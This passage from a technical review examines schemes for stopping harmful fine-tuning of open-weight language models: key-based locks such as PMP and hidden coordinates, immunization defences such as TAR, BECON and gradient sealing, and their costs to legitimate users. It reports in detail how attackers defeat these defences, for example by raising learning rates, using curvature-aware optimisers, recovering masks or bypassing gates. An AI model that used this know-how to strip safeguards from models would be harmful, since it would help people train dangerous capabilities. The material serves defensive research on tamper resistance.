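Wang and colleagues argue that pretraining finds the best values for the trained weights only while the others stay fixed. The slope of the pretraining loss is then zero for the trained weights but may not be for the frozen ones. Let *s* be the slope for the frozen weights, *g* the gradient that fine-tuning follows, *g*ᶠ the part of it that belongs to the frozen weights, and *H* the Hessian. One step with learning rate *η* changes the pretraining loss by about

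−*η* (*s* · *g*ᶠ) + ½*η*² (*g*ᵀ*Hg*).

Wang and colleagues assume that the loss is nearly flat in the directions of the trained weights, because training has settled them, and that it curves upwards in the directions of the frozen weights. The second term is then positive whenever fine-tuning moves the frozen weights. They conclude that, for small enough steps, the pretraining loss rises on average by at least a constant times *η*².

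This doesn't follow, because the first term is proportional to *η* and outweighs the second when steps are small. They concede in their proof sketch that the first term's sign is not guaranteed. For a single frozen weight with a slope of 1, a fine-tuning gradient of 1 and a curvature of 100, a step with *η* = 0.1 changes the loss by −0.1 + 0.5, a rise of 0.4. With *η* = 0.001, the change is −0.001 + 0.00005, so the loss falls.

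The argument also doesn't distinguish locked models from ordinary ones. Ordinary pretraining aims for a minimum, where every slope is zero, so any step from there along a curved direction raises the pretraining loss by an amount proportional to *η*². Ordinary models still fine-tune well because the user wants a lower loss on the new task. The lock therefore depends on the frozen directions being unusually steep.

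To check this, Wang and colleagues plotted the loss along two random directions. The loss stayed nearly flat when only the trained weights changed and rose sharply when all the weights did. That supports the assumption, although fine-tuning does not move in random directions. The selection rule gives some reason to doubt it, because the rule freezes the weights with the smallest gradients, and the loss was least sensitive to those weights early in training. Steep directions should also matter less at lower learning rates, but the gap between locked and ordinary models was about the same at all three rates tested.

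### Results on GLUE

Wang and colleagues pretrained two small language models from scratch, GPT-2 and a 1.1-billion-parameter model built like TinyLlama, each with and without the mask. They then fine-tuned the models on GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. Each entry gives accuracy in percent before and after full fine-tuning without the key.

| Test | TinyLlama, ordinary | TinyLlama, PMP | GPT-2, ordinary | GPT-2, PMP |
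|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality (CoLA) | 37.0 → 68.4 | 63.7 → 61.6 | 38.4 → 53.5 | 50.3 → 50.1 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 50.7 → 83.1 | 50.8 → 76.0 | 50.0 → 79.2 | 50.0 → 65.9 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 31.6 → 71.3 | 40.2 → 69.4 | 67.2 → 68.1 | 58.6 → 61.4 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 36.8 → 86.5 | 38.7 → 78.2 | 37.2 → 56.6 | 37.4 → 38.8 |
| Similarity (STS-B) | 16.1 → 32.5 | 16.5 → 22.4 | 12.5 → 20.6 | 11.9 → 18.3 |
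| Inference (MNLI, matched) | 36.8 → 71.2 | 32.8 → 59.5 | 35.9 → 36.4 | 35.0 → 33.3 |
| Inference (MNLI, mismatched) | 33.4 → 71.3 | 32.6 → 58.5 | 36.0 → 39.1 | 35.1 → 31.8 |
| Question answering (QNLI) | 50.6 → 79.4 | 50.7 → 63.8 | 49.4 → 51.2 | 48.2 → 50.5 |
| Inference (RTE) | 52.7 → 54.2 | 53.8 → 46.6 | 52.7 → 55.6 | 51.0 → 47.3 |
| Average | 38.4 → 68.6 | 42.2 → 59.6 | 42.1 → 51.2 | 42.0 → 44.2 |

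The PMP models finished lower on every test, with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. With LoRA, the TinyLlama version averaged 58.8 against 66.4, and the GPT-2 version averaged 47.0 against 54.0. Training for more epochs didn't close the gap.

But the locked TinyLlama still improved a lot with fine-tuning. On sentiment, duplicate questions and matched MNLI, it gained about four fifths as much as the ordinary model. The lock worked much better on QNLI, where the locked model gained less than half as much. GPT-2 improved little after PMP, but on several tests the ordinary GPT-2 hardly improved either. The experiments don't yield a locking factor, because they measured how much the models improved and not how much training it took to reach a given score.

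Authorised users recover only part of the fine-tuning performance that the lock removes, so a customer with the key would get a model that adapts worse than an ordinary one. On TinyLlama, fine-tuning with the mask matched or beat fine-tuning without it on every test, with the largest differences on CoLA, QQP, STS-B and MNLI. Wang and colleagues describe the recovery as partial and show it only in a chart, without exact scores.

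### Whether the locked model keeps its abilities

Wang and colleagues conclude that PMP preserves the model's capability, because scores before fine-tuning are similar with and without it. Sakamoto and colleagues object that many of those scores are close to chance, so the comparison is weak evidence about how much capability the lock removes. Random guessing scores 50 percent on SST-2 and QNLI, and 33 percent on MNLI, which has three possible answers. The ordinary TinyLlama scores 31.6 on MRPC, the same as a model that answers "no" to every question. On CoLA, the model scores 37.0 without PMP and 63.7 with it, but always answering "yes" would score higher than both, because about 69 percent of the test sentences are grammatical.

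The models had also received very little training before the test. Pretraining ran for 20,000 updates of 32 sequences, each 256 tokens long, or about 164 million tokens in total. That is 0.15 tokens for each of the model's 1.1 billion weights, far below the roughly 20 that make the best use of computation. Leaving 30 percent of the weights at random values might do little harm at this stage but much more in a model trained long enough to need them.

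PMP may reduce a model's capacity because the masked-out weights are not trained. Sakamoto and colleagues raise this concern, but they wrongly say that those weights take no part in running the model. Reduced capacity might also explain the GLUE results, since a model that learned less in pretraining may be a worse starting point for fine-tuning. One control experiment suggests that this is not the whole explanation. When Wang and colleagues froze a random 30 percent of the weights instead, fine-tuning without the key went better on most tests, so the choice of weights matters and not just their number.

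The other criticism is that the evidence for the mask's secrecy assumes an uninformed attacker. Wang and colleagues found that the gradients of trained and frozen weights overlap too much for an observer to tell them apart reliably, but their observer doesn't know what fraction of the weights is frozen or how masking affects the gradients. Kerckhoffs's principle is to assume that the attacker knows the method, and such an attacker could study models made with it. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that other statistics, such as the size of the weights or the curvature, might reveal the mask. Nobody has shown how much of the mask an attacker could recover this way, or how much they would need to break the lock.

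### Hiding the coordinates

A developer can also rewrite a finished model's weights and keep the details secret as a key. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unmerging*, used this approach against merging, which means combining the weights of several models fine-tuned from the same base. Their method, MergeLock, multiplies neighbouring attention matrices by random matrices and their inverses, which cancel when the model runs. Merging a protected model with another usually cut performance by more than 95 percent. An authorised user can restore the original weights with the random matrices, which are the key.

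Such a key protects less against fine-tuning, because an attacker who can undo the symmetry needs only an equivalent version of the weights that trains well, not the original weights.

*Secret Coordinates* (Choi, 2026), a final project for an applied cryptography course at MIT, is an early attempt to measure how much this kind of key helps. It describes a game in which an authorised editor and an adversary both try to make the same change to a published model. The measure is the lowest cost of making the change without the key, divided by the lowest cost with it. This ratio compares two people working on the same locked model, whereas the locking factor compares a locked model with the original. The ratio depends on which kinds of edit the adversary may use.

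Suppose a model has two internal features, and the desired edit doubles the first and switches off the second. In the original coordinates, the edit takes two numbers, one to scale each feature. Before publication, the developer secretly rotates the coordinates by 45 degrees and adjusts the next layer so that the outputs stay the same. Each published feature is now an equal mixture of the two originals. The same edit now requires mixing the published features, and someone who can only rescale them one at a time cannot reproduce any of it.

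Choi proves a general version for a two-layer network without activation functions. With *d* features and a random rotation, the best feature-by-feature edit without the key captures on average

2/(*d* + 2)

of the desired change, measured by its squared size. For two features this is one half, and for 1,024 features it is 0.2 percent. The formula leaves out any part of the edit that scales all features equally, since rotation cannot hide that.

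The protection disappears if the adversary can use denser edits. Changing coordinates doesn't change an update's rank, so LoRA can represent the hidden edit at the same rank as before. Rescaling eight of 1,024 features takes eight numbers with the key and about 16,000 without it, 2,048 times as many. But 16,000 numbers is an ordinary size for a LoRA update to one matrix, so needing that many would hardly deter anyone. Choi acknowledges this limit and lists full fine-tuning, distillation and recovery of the hidden coordinates among the attacks the method does not stop. The experiments covered only simplified linear models.

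Cryptographers also expect more from a key than a ratio measured against known attacks. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines a scheme for disguising published weights as secure only if any attacker with limited computing power has a negligible chance of success. Yang, Tang and colleagues found that existing schemes offered only informal guarantees, and recovered original weights from TaylorMLP, a prominent one. Their definitions cover attempts to recover the weights, run the model more efficiently or learn about the original from the released version. Choi's game adds unauthorised editing. Neither PMP nor hidden coordinates has been proved secure against every attacker with limited computing power.

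### Who gets a key, and what happens if it leaks

A key would let a developer decide separately who may run a model and who may adapt it. The developer could publish the weights for everyone, give keys to vetted hospitals or safety researchers, and give keys to others as it learned about the risks. It could also release the key to everyone later. However, the PMP mask unlocks fine-tuning for every task, so once someone has the mask, only a contract or the law limits what they train the model to do.

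A key can instead control particular abilities. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes models of 180 and 650 million parameters, pretrained to work in two arrangements of the same weights. The key specifies which attention heads and neurons to swap between layers, affecting about 5 percent of the weights. The developer then trains those weights on private data in the keyed arrangement. One model recalled all 400 invented biographies with the key and none without it. Fine-tuning the public arrangement on half of the biographies revealed nothing about the other half. An incomplete key was almost useless until more than 90 percent of it was correct.

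This approach leaves the public model open to fine-tuning. Invented biographies are a favourable test because an attacker cannot find the missing biographies anywhere else. If a skill can be taught from public data, anyone could train it into the public arrangement. El Feghali and colleagues also found that a simple detector could partly identify the swapped weights by their size, though not how to rearrange them. Sakamoto and colleagues suspect that PMP leaves this kind of trace.

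The key for the 650-million-parameter model takes up only about 13 kilobytes, so it is easy to distribute and to leak. The risk grows with the number of holders. If 100 organisations each had an independent 1 percent chance of leaking a key in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 63 percent. Under PMP, they would all hold the same mask, so a leaked copy wouldn't identify its source. An authorised user could also reveal the mask unintentionally by publishing a fine-tuned model. Hardware that lets holders use a key without copying it could reduce some of these risks.

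Developers of private models can replace a compromised key more easily. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes AdaLoc, in which the key is a small set of important weights that the owner removes from the model. Without them the model is useless, and a locked model scored 1.02 percent on an image test with 100 categories. The owner confines later updates to those weights and sends authorised users only the new values. But a leaked key would still unlock the version it was made for.

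With PMP, the developer chooses the mask before pretraining, so replacing a leaked mask means pretraining another model. The old weights would stay in circulation, and anyone with the leaked mask could fine-tune them as well as an authorised user can.

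## Resisting only harmful training

A developer can try to limit what people can teach a model, rather than who can fine-tune it, so that training on harmful data achieves little while other training works as usual. Researchers call this immunization. The hospital and everyone else download the same weights, and nobody needs a key. But the developer has to decide in advance which training counts as harmful, and every method so far needs examples of it.

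### The first defences

Two methods from 2024 became the usual points of comparison. Representation Noising trains a model until its internal signals for harmful text resemble random noise, which should leave little information for fine-tuning to use. TAR repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during the model's training and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attacks fail. Both methods require harmful examples like those an attacker would use. Some developers also hoped that unlearning, which suppresses knowledge a model already has, would make that knowledge hard to restore. Unlearning requires examples of the knowledge to be suppressed.

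Rosati and colleagues tested nine of these defences with the same relearning test as SpecDef, which has a target of 60 percent accuracy on hazardous biology. The table gives the average number of steps to reach the target at four learning rates, for Llama-3.1-8B without a defence and with each of five of the nine defences. Where no run reached the target within 510 steps, it gives the final accuracy instead. ELM, RMU and NPO are unlearning methods.

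| Defence | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | not reached (56%) | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| NPO | not reached (51%) | 66 | 40 | 46 |
| Representation Noising | not reached (47%) | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | not reached (31%) | 126 | 66 | 66 |

At the lowest learning rate, seven of the nine defences held for all 510 steps, so a developer who tested only that rate would have thought them sound. But an attacker can choose a higher rate, and at 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁵ all nine failed within 70 steps on average. TAR lasted longest, at 66 steps, compared with 20 for ELM and 10 for the undefended model at their fastest. ELM is the fairer comparison, because the undefended model started at 48 percent accuracy and so had less to learn. TAR therefore roughly tripled the number of steps the attacker needed, but 20 steps is very few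 to begin with. Rosati and colleagues also report that optimisers that adjust for curvature undid the earlier defences very easily, but not SpecDef.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) widened the comparison to 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering. They tried 40 settings for each pairing of model and tampering method, and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. This rule excludes attacks that make a model compliant but useless. They scored harm from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly a model answered forbidden requests.

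Every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. Undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90, and in a smaller test Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, so greater size gave no protection. Ordinary safety training had no consistent effect either. The Qwen3 models with further training after pretraining ended up somewhat less harmful than the base versions, but the Llama 3 models with such training ended up more harmful than theirs.

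Five of the 21 were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but before any attack the TAR version answered about 18 percent of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with 45 percent for the undefended model. About 8 points of that loss came from answers that ignored the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, four of the seven changed the average score under malicious attack by no more than 0.04. Two others ruined the Llama models' abilities but still left average scores of 0.70 or more. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

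The defences did better against a deliberately weak attack of at most 64 training steps, with only 2 percent harmful data. This attack resembles the safety setting, where a firm trains briefly on data that happens to contain a few bad examples. With tuned settings, a defence called Booster reduced the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. The same tuned defences failed against the full-strength attack.

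### Making one task badly conditioned

These defences came without a precise account of what makes a model immune. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, gave one for a simple case. They divide a model into a feature extractor, which turns each input into a list of numbers, and a final layer, which turns those numbers into an answer. The attacker leaves the extractor as it is and trains only a new final layer for the harmful task, a procedure known as linear probing. The model is immunized if it meets three conditions:

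1. On the harmful task, the Hessian's condition number is much larger with the extractor than it would be if the final layer worked on the raw inputs.
2. On other tasks, the condition number is no larger than with the raw inputs.
3. The model still performs about as well on its original task.

Suppose the extractor is a matrix *θ* and the loss is the squared error. The Hessian for the final layer is then

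*θ*ᵀ*Kθ*

where *K* records how much the inputs vary in each direction. The extractor is the same for every task, but *K* differs between tasks, and the developer has to exploit that difference.

For example, suppose each input is two numbers. Their variances are 4 and 1 in the harmful data and 1 and 4 in the harmless data, so both tasks start with a condition number of 4. An extractor that doubles the first number multiplies its variance by four. The harmful variances become 16 and 1, for a condition number of 16, while the harmless ones become 4 and 4, for a condition number of 1. The harmful task is now harder to learn by gradient descent, and the harmless one is easier.

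If both datasets had variances of 4 and 1, any extractor would affect the two tasks equally, so immunization would be impossible. More generally, Zheng and colleagues conclude that no extractor can worsen the conditioning of one task while improving the other if the two datasets have the same principal directions in the same order of importance.

That claim is too strong. Suppose the harmless variances are 100 and 1 and the harmful ones are 2 and 1, with the same directions in the same order. Dividing the first number by 10 divides its variance by 100, which reduces the harmless condition number from 100 to 1 and raises the harmful one from 2 to 50. Immunization clearly fails when the relative variances match as well as the directions. Similarity is still a serious obstacle for language models, because harmful and harmless requests use the same language and much of the same knowledge, so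 their internal signals probably vary in similar ways.

To find a suitable extractor, Zheng and colleagues add two regularizers (penalty terms) to the ordinary training loss. For a matrix with a given set of singular values, these are:

- **To improve conditioning:** ½ × (largest² − mean of the squares)
- **To worsen conditioning:** 1 / [½ × (mean of the squares − smallest²)]

With singular values of 3 and 1, the mean of the squares is 5, so the terms equal 2 and 0.5. With singular values of 10 and 1, they equal 24.75 and 0.04. Training lowers both terms, applying the one that improves conditioning to the Hessian of the original task and the other to the Hessian of the harmful task. Zheng and colleagues prove that small enough steps on either term alone move the condition number in the intended direction, provided the relevant extreme singular value is unique. They acknowledge that this guarantee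 may not hold when training combines both terms with the ordinary loss, so the developer has to balance them by trial and error.

The developer needs typical inputs for the harmful task but not the answers, because *K* depends only on the inputs. For the original task, the developer needs ordinary labelled data.

The first experiments used harmless tasks in place of harmful ones. With data on house sales, the group tried to make a house's price hard to predict while keeping its plot size easy to predict. The condition number rose 19-fold for price and fell to about a twentieth for plot size. Using only the term that worsens conditioning raised both condition numbers, by factors of 90 and 72 respectively. With handwritten digits, the group tested all 90 ordered pairs, treating recognition of one digit as the harmful task and recognition of the other as the original task. The method worked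 for every pair, while directly minimising the difference between the two condition numbers failed for 32.

They then applied the method to two image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The tasks to block were recognising car models (Cars) and guessing the country where a photo was taken (Country211). The table shows how many times larger each condition number became, and ImageNet accuracy before and after.

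| Classifier and blocked task | Blocked task | ImageNet | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Cars | 2.4 | 0.70 | 68.2 → 62.4 |
| ResNet18, Country211 | 3.3 | 0.40 | 68.2 → 65.0 |
| ViT, Cars | 7.9 | 0.32 | 81.8 → 82.8 |
| ViT, Country211 | 20.9 | 0.70 | 81.8 → 83.2 |

The separation between tasks is real, and new final layers learned to recognise cars more slowly, but the changes are small. Even if training time grew in full proportion to the condition number, the attacker would need only 2 to 21 times as many steps.

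The attack is also unusually weak because it trains only the final layer. An attacker who trains the whole model can change the extractor, and the theory doesn't cover that case. In the linear case, the attacker can compute the best final layer for a squared-error loss with an exact formula, without gradient descent. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge the restriction to linear models and linear probing as a practical limit. Their work is most useful as a definition and as an explanation of when tasks can be separated.

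### Flattening the harmful loss

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* proposes BECON, which applies the idea to large language models. BECON builds on the earlier argument that slow training requires small gradients as well as a high condition number. The developer needs harmful questions with harmful answers to shape the harmful loss, and harmful requests with refusals for ordinary safety training.

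To make the gradients small, BECON takes a trial step of fixed length in the direction that reduces the harmful loss fastest and measures how far the loss falls. For a short step, the fall is roughly the step length times the gradient length, so a step of length 0.01 with a gradient of length 5 lowers the loss by about 0.05. Training then penalises this fall, which flattens the harmful loss around the released weights. The penalty gives most weight to the examples whose loss changes most.

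To raise the condition number, BECON estimates the Hessian's largest and smallest non-zero curvatures from gradients. It divides each batch of harmful examples into groups and computes a gradient for each. In an approximate Hessian built from these gradients, the largest curvature is at least the squared length of the longest gradient, up to a constant, and the smallest non-zero curvature is at most the squared length of the shortest. Training lengthens the longest gradient and shortens the shortest, which requires two extra gradient computations per step. This can be compatible with the aim of small gradients if the gradients of different groups largely cancel when averaged.

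Nguyen and colleagues tested the result on Llama-2-7B by training it with LoRA on only harmful examples from BeaverTails. The table shows the percentage of the model's answers to malicious prompts after this training that a moderation model flagged as harmful.

| Epochs of harmful training | TAR | Representation Noising | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6 | 13.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 50.6 | 16.3 | 3.4 |
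| 20 | 54.5 | 15.7 | 27.5 |
| 50 | 55.1 | 43.4 | 50.2 |
| 100 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 52.5 |

BECON protects very well at first, but Representation Noising does better by 20 epochs, and by 100 the three are nearly level. An attacker can get much the same effect with less training by raising the learning rate. In a companion test that appears to have used five epochs throughout, the share of harmful answers with BECON rose from 1.0 percent at a rate of 10⁻⁵ to 34 percent at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 48 percent at 10⁻⁴.

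Nguyen and colleagues say that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it. They interpret the similar scores under the strongest attacks as a sign of a limit shared by current open-weight defences. But neither comparison includes an undefended model, so the scores of 50 to 56 percent may be where this kind of training levels off even without a defence, in which case the defences no longer had any effect.

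The method largely preserves the model's ability to learn harmless tasks. After ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the immunized model solved 16.0 percent, compared with 18.2 percent for the original. After fine-tuning to classify news articles, it outperformed the original, 88.5 percent to 84.1. The method did damage some of the model's existing knowledge, lowering its accuracy on the science questions in ARC-Easy from 76.3 to 71.7 percent before any fine-tuning.

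BECON also strengthened unlearning. After NPO removed hazardous biology knowledge from the model Zephyr-7B, three epochs of relearning raised its accuracy on the subject from 26 to 51 percent. With BECON added, accuracy stayed at 26 percent. When the attacker had 60 training examples, accuracy reached 63 percent without BECON and 36 percent with it. In this test, however, the attacker's examples came from the same collection that the developer used for unlearning.

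### Blocking gradients from harmful data

A more direct approach is to find the parts of the network that would learn the harmful material and keep gradients from reaching them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, did this with gates in the feed-forward blocks of Llama and Qwen models. A gate multiplies its input signal *h* by a set of weights *w* to give a number *u*, then applies an activation function to *u*. The gradient for the gate's weights has the form

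*c* × slope of the activation at *u* × *h*

where *c* depends on the rest of the network. For the activation these models use, the slope is 0.5 at *u* = 0, about −0.05 at −4 and about −0.001 at −9. If harmful text always produced a *u* of −9, the gate's weights would receive gradients about 500 times smaller than at zero.

The developer needs a sample of the forbidden material, called a proxy set, and ordinary data for preserving the model's other abilities. The method works in three stages:

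1. **Expose.** Briefly fine-tune a disposable copy of the model on the proxy set.
2. **Localize.** Find the gates whose *u* rises most during this training. In the settings that Li and colleagues used for closer analysis, these were 5 percent of the gates in each of two to four layers.
3. **Seal.** Return to the original weights and train the model to keep *u* below a negative threshold at those gates when it reads the proxy set. The same training suppresses forbidden answers and preserves normal ones.

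This design lets the developer protect against knowledge the model doesn't yet have. To test this, Li and colleagues used TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors. They chose 20 authors the model had never encountered and divided the facts about them into two pools. The attacker always trained on one pool, and the developer prepared the model with either the same pool or the other one. The table shows how much of the attacker's material the model could reproduce after five epochs, measured as extraction strength in percent.

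| Model | No defence | Sealed with different facts | Sealed with the same facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.3 | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.4 | 19.9 | 9.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6 | 18.0 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 6.7 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 26.4 | 21.8 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 90.9 | 92.9 | 45.1 |

A developer who had the attacker's exact facts could cut learning by about half or more. With different facts, the benefit was much smaller, and it disappeared on two of the six models. The different facts were still about the same 20 people, so a real developer who had to guess the attacker's data would probably do worse. When the facts were the same, an existing method that combines NPO with a search for flat regions of the loss beat gradient sealing on four of the six models, which suggests that much of the benefit came from suppressing those particular answers.

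Another measure counts only attacks that leave the model with at least 90 percent of its normal performance. With different facts, the most that such an attack could extract from Llama-3.2-1B was 50 percent without sealing and 28 percent with it. For Llama-3.1-8B, however, sealing raised the figure from 54 to 86 percent.

In the smallest Qwen model, Li and colleagues found that only about 3 percent of the values at the selected gates lay below the threshold of −4 at release, so the seal was far from complete. Sealing had reduced the average size of the slope from 0.40 to 0.31, and ten epochs of attack brought it back to 0.37. Shrinking the gradient may also be less effective against the Adam optimizer, which largely cancels out differences in gradient size.

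In a test on real hazardous knowledge, a sealed Zephyr-7B answered 34 percent of biology questions correctly after an attack, compared with 65 percent for the undefended model. But ordinary unlearning with RMU did about as well, at 35 percent, and the attack used only one low learning rate, 4 × 10⁻⁶, for 150 steps. Some defences in Rosati and colleagues' test withstood 510 steps at a low rate but failed at higher ones, so this result is little evidence of how the sealed model would fare against a determined attacker.

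Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, try to completely block gradients from harmful examples. Their Unidirectional Safety Gate sits after the model's last main layer. The developer runs harmful examples through the model and finds directions in which the resulting vectors have almost no component. During later training, the gate measures what share of each new vector lies in those directions. If the share is below a threshold, the gate treats the example as harmful and passes no gradient back to the earlier layers.

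Suppose all the known harmful vectors lie along the horizontal axis, leaving the vertical direction unused. The vector (5, 0.1) has a vertical share of 0.02 and looks harmful, while (3, 2) has a share of 0.55 and passes.

The gate contains a layer that multiplies each vector by the square of its component in the unused directions, followed by an adapter that divides by the same number. For (3, 2) the multiplier is 2² = 4, so the layer gives (12, 8) and the adapter restores (3, 2). Because the two steps together leave the vector unchanged, the exact gradient also passes through unchanged, with the division undoing any shrinking from a small multiplier. The blocking therefore comes from the threshold rule, which works only if the person training the model runs it.

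Huang and colleagues handle this by assuming a release in which most weights are open but the provider protects a small part, for example by encrypting it or merging it with neighbouring computations. They exclude attackers who delete, bypass or replace that part. They describe the gate as a mechanism for such a release, not a finished product. The assumption fails for ordinary open weights, where the attacker controls every step of training.

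Within these limits, the gate reportedly kept Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate at its original 1 to 4 percent after harmful training on three datasets. Without the gate, the same training raised the rate to between 37 and 78 percent. Results for Qwen3-14B were similar. But Huang and colleagues set the threshold so that the gate blocked every harmful example in the developer's collection, and that collection covered the attacker's data. For two of the datasets, they used the same 100 examples to build the gate and to attack the model. The attack trained only layers below the gate, and those layers received no gradient from blocked examples, so the attack success rate was almost certain to stay the same.

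The gate let through every harmless example on two datasets, but on BeaverTails, where harmful and harmless examples are more alike, it blocked 21 percent of the harmless ones for Qwen and 31 percent for Llama. Separating the two kinds gets harder with more harmful examples, because together they use up more of the available directions. The exact version of the method worked for only tens of examples, and the approximate version separates the two kinds less well as the collection grows. Huang and colleagues also concede that harmful examples that get past the gate can gradually distort the model until the gate stops detecting the rest.

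### What the developer has to foresee

Selective defences allow the legitimate fine-tuning that a general lock obstructs. A hospital could train a BECON model on medical records without a key and with only a modest loss in performance. But the developer must predict the harm accurately. In the gradient-sealing tests on Qwen3.5-9B, preparing the model with the same facts the attacker used halved what the attacker could teach it, while preparing it with other facts about the same people had no effect. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that BECON may weaken when the harmful behaviour differs from the examples used to prepare the model.

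A selective defence cannot recognise all harmful training, because some of it uses harmless data. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on data with no harmful examples to block also made models more willing to answer forbidden requests. Other training data have both good and bad uses. If a developer makes it hard to teach a model chemistry that would help a poisoner, the developer also obstructs students who need the same chemistry.

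A general lock avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on what the data mean, but it would obstruct the hospital's fine-tuning as much as the poisoner's.

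## What a lock costs legitimate users

Papers on locking usually address the burden on legitimate users by reporting that the locked model keeps its utility. But "utility" can mean the quality of the model's answers, the cost of running it, or the freedom to adapt it.

Most of the published evidence concerns answer quality. Rosati and colleagues cite benchmark scores and perplexity as evidence that SpecDef preserves utility, and Wang and colleagues compare the test scores of PMP models and ordinary models before fine-tuning. In the formal definition of locking, "utility preservation" limits only how much worse the published model may do on each task. Sakamoto and colleagues measure running cost separately and in detail. They also write that a practical defence must not disadvantage legitimate users, by which they mean that the model should give similar outputs at about the same size and running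 cost. This requirement protects people who run the model but doesn't cover those who want to train it.

Researchers consider users' freedom to adapt a model mainly in work on selective defences. For example, Nguyen and colleagues checked that a BECON model can still learn school mathematics. A general lock removes this freedom on purpose, so the harm to legitimate users depends on how much they would have used it.

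### What people do with open weights

Hugging Face (2026) counted more than two million public models on its site in 2025 and says users increasingly make new models and adapters from existing ones. It later counted 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, with roughly 180 to 210 more appearing every day, according to a report quoted by Constellation Research. Alibaba puts the number at more than 300,000 (Fortune, 2026). These totals overstate the amount of fine-tuning, because derivatives include quantized copies, which store the weights at lower precision and usually need no training.

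In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) found 191,072 links between a parent and a fine-tuned child among 1.86 million models, or about one for every ten models. The count leaves out LoRA-style adapters and models whose makers didn't record a parent.

Developers also build new models from fine-tuned ones. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 18 direct descendants, 13 of them quantized and five fine-tuned. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had descendants of their own, and the whole family grew to 147 models. A lock on the base model would hinder every later generation too, unless somebody removed it. It could also affect many projects at once. According to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, fine-tuned models with more than a handful of downloads increasingly come from five families: Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Google's models and DeepSeek.

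Downloads, however, suggest that people want models that are cheaper to run at least as much as they want adapted ones. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examined the most popular models on Hugging Face, which account for about half of all downloads. In 2025, quantized models made up 12.2 percent of downloads in this group, and models made with LoRA and similar methods made up 8.8 percent. These figures understate fine-tuning, because a company that downloads a base model once and trains a private version counts as a single download of the base model.

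Laufer and colleagues sorted models by technical task rather than field, so their data do not show how much medicine or law depends on fine-tuning. In 23 percent of parent–child pairs, the child had a different task from its parent, often classifying text instead of generating it. Users who fine-tune a text generator into a classifier might lose least under DLR-Lock, which did not increase the number of training steps needed to classify film reviews, although each step took longer.

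Base models tend to list many languages, while their descendants list one or a few, most often English. More than three quarters of the models that list any language include English, and Chinese comes second with 4.4 percent. Speakers of languages that a base model handles badly may have the most to gain from fine-tuning, but a count of existing models provides little information about them.

### Research and repair

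Researchers also compute gradients and fine-tune models without intending to publish a new one. They use influence functions, which combine gradients with an estimate of the loss's curvature, to identify which training examples shaped an answer. They also fine-tune models to see how dangerous they could become, as Wallace did with gpt-oss and Hossain and colleagues did with 21 models. Casper and colleagues consider such tests necessary for judging the risks of open weights. Fine-tuning can also repair a flaw found after release, when the developer can no longer recall the copies.

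The table shows how each kind of lock would probably affect these uses. Some entries follow from how the locks work rather than from direct tests.

| Use | SpecDef | DLR-Lock | PMP without the key | BECON and similar defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model | Larger model | Slower | No change | No change |
| Quantizing it | Breaks the model | Uncertain | Little change | Little change |
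| Harmless fine-tuning or repair | Breaks the model at usual learning rates | Slower, often with a worse result | Worse result | Mostly works |
| Testing how dangerous it could become | As above | As above | As above | Harder by design |
| Studying gradients for the weights | Distorted gradients | More memory and time | No change | Misleading for harmful data |

Selective defences still let a hospital fine-tune the model for its own work, but they hinder a safety researcher, who has to train the model on harmful data just as an attacker would. If a defence makes the gradients on that data small, the researcher may wrongly conclude that the model cannot learn the dangerous skill.

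Locking does not hinder all gradient research. To see which words of a prompt influenced an answer, researchers use the gradient of the output with respect to the input. SpecDef leaves that gradient unchanged apart from rounding, because the locked model computes the same function. DLR-Lock preserves the function only approximately and replaces every feed-forward block, so anyone studying the locked model's internals is studying a different network from the one the developer pretrained. Sakamoto and colleagues say that the lock leaves inspection unaffected, which is fair for testing the model's behaviour but not for studying its original weights.

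More computing power does not always make up for a lock. When Sakamoto and colleagues limited the fine-tuning data to one or five million tokens of Wikipedia text, the locked Qwen3-0.6B's best loss stayed about 0.12 above the original's, so its perplexity was about 13 percent higher. Much of this gap may come from the locked model's worse starting point, but a hospital with few records still could not close it by renting more processors.

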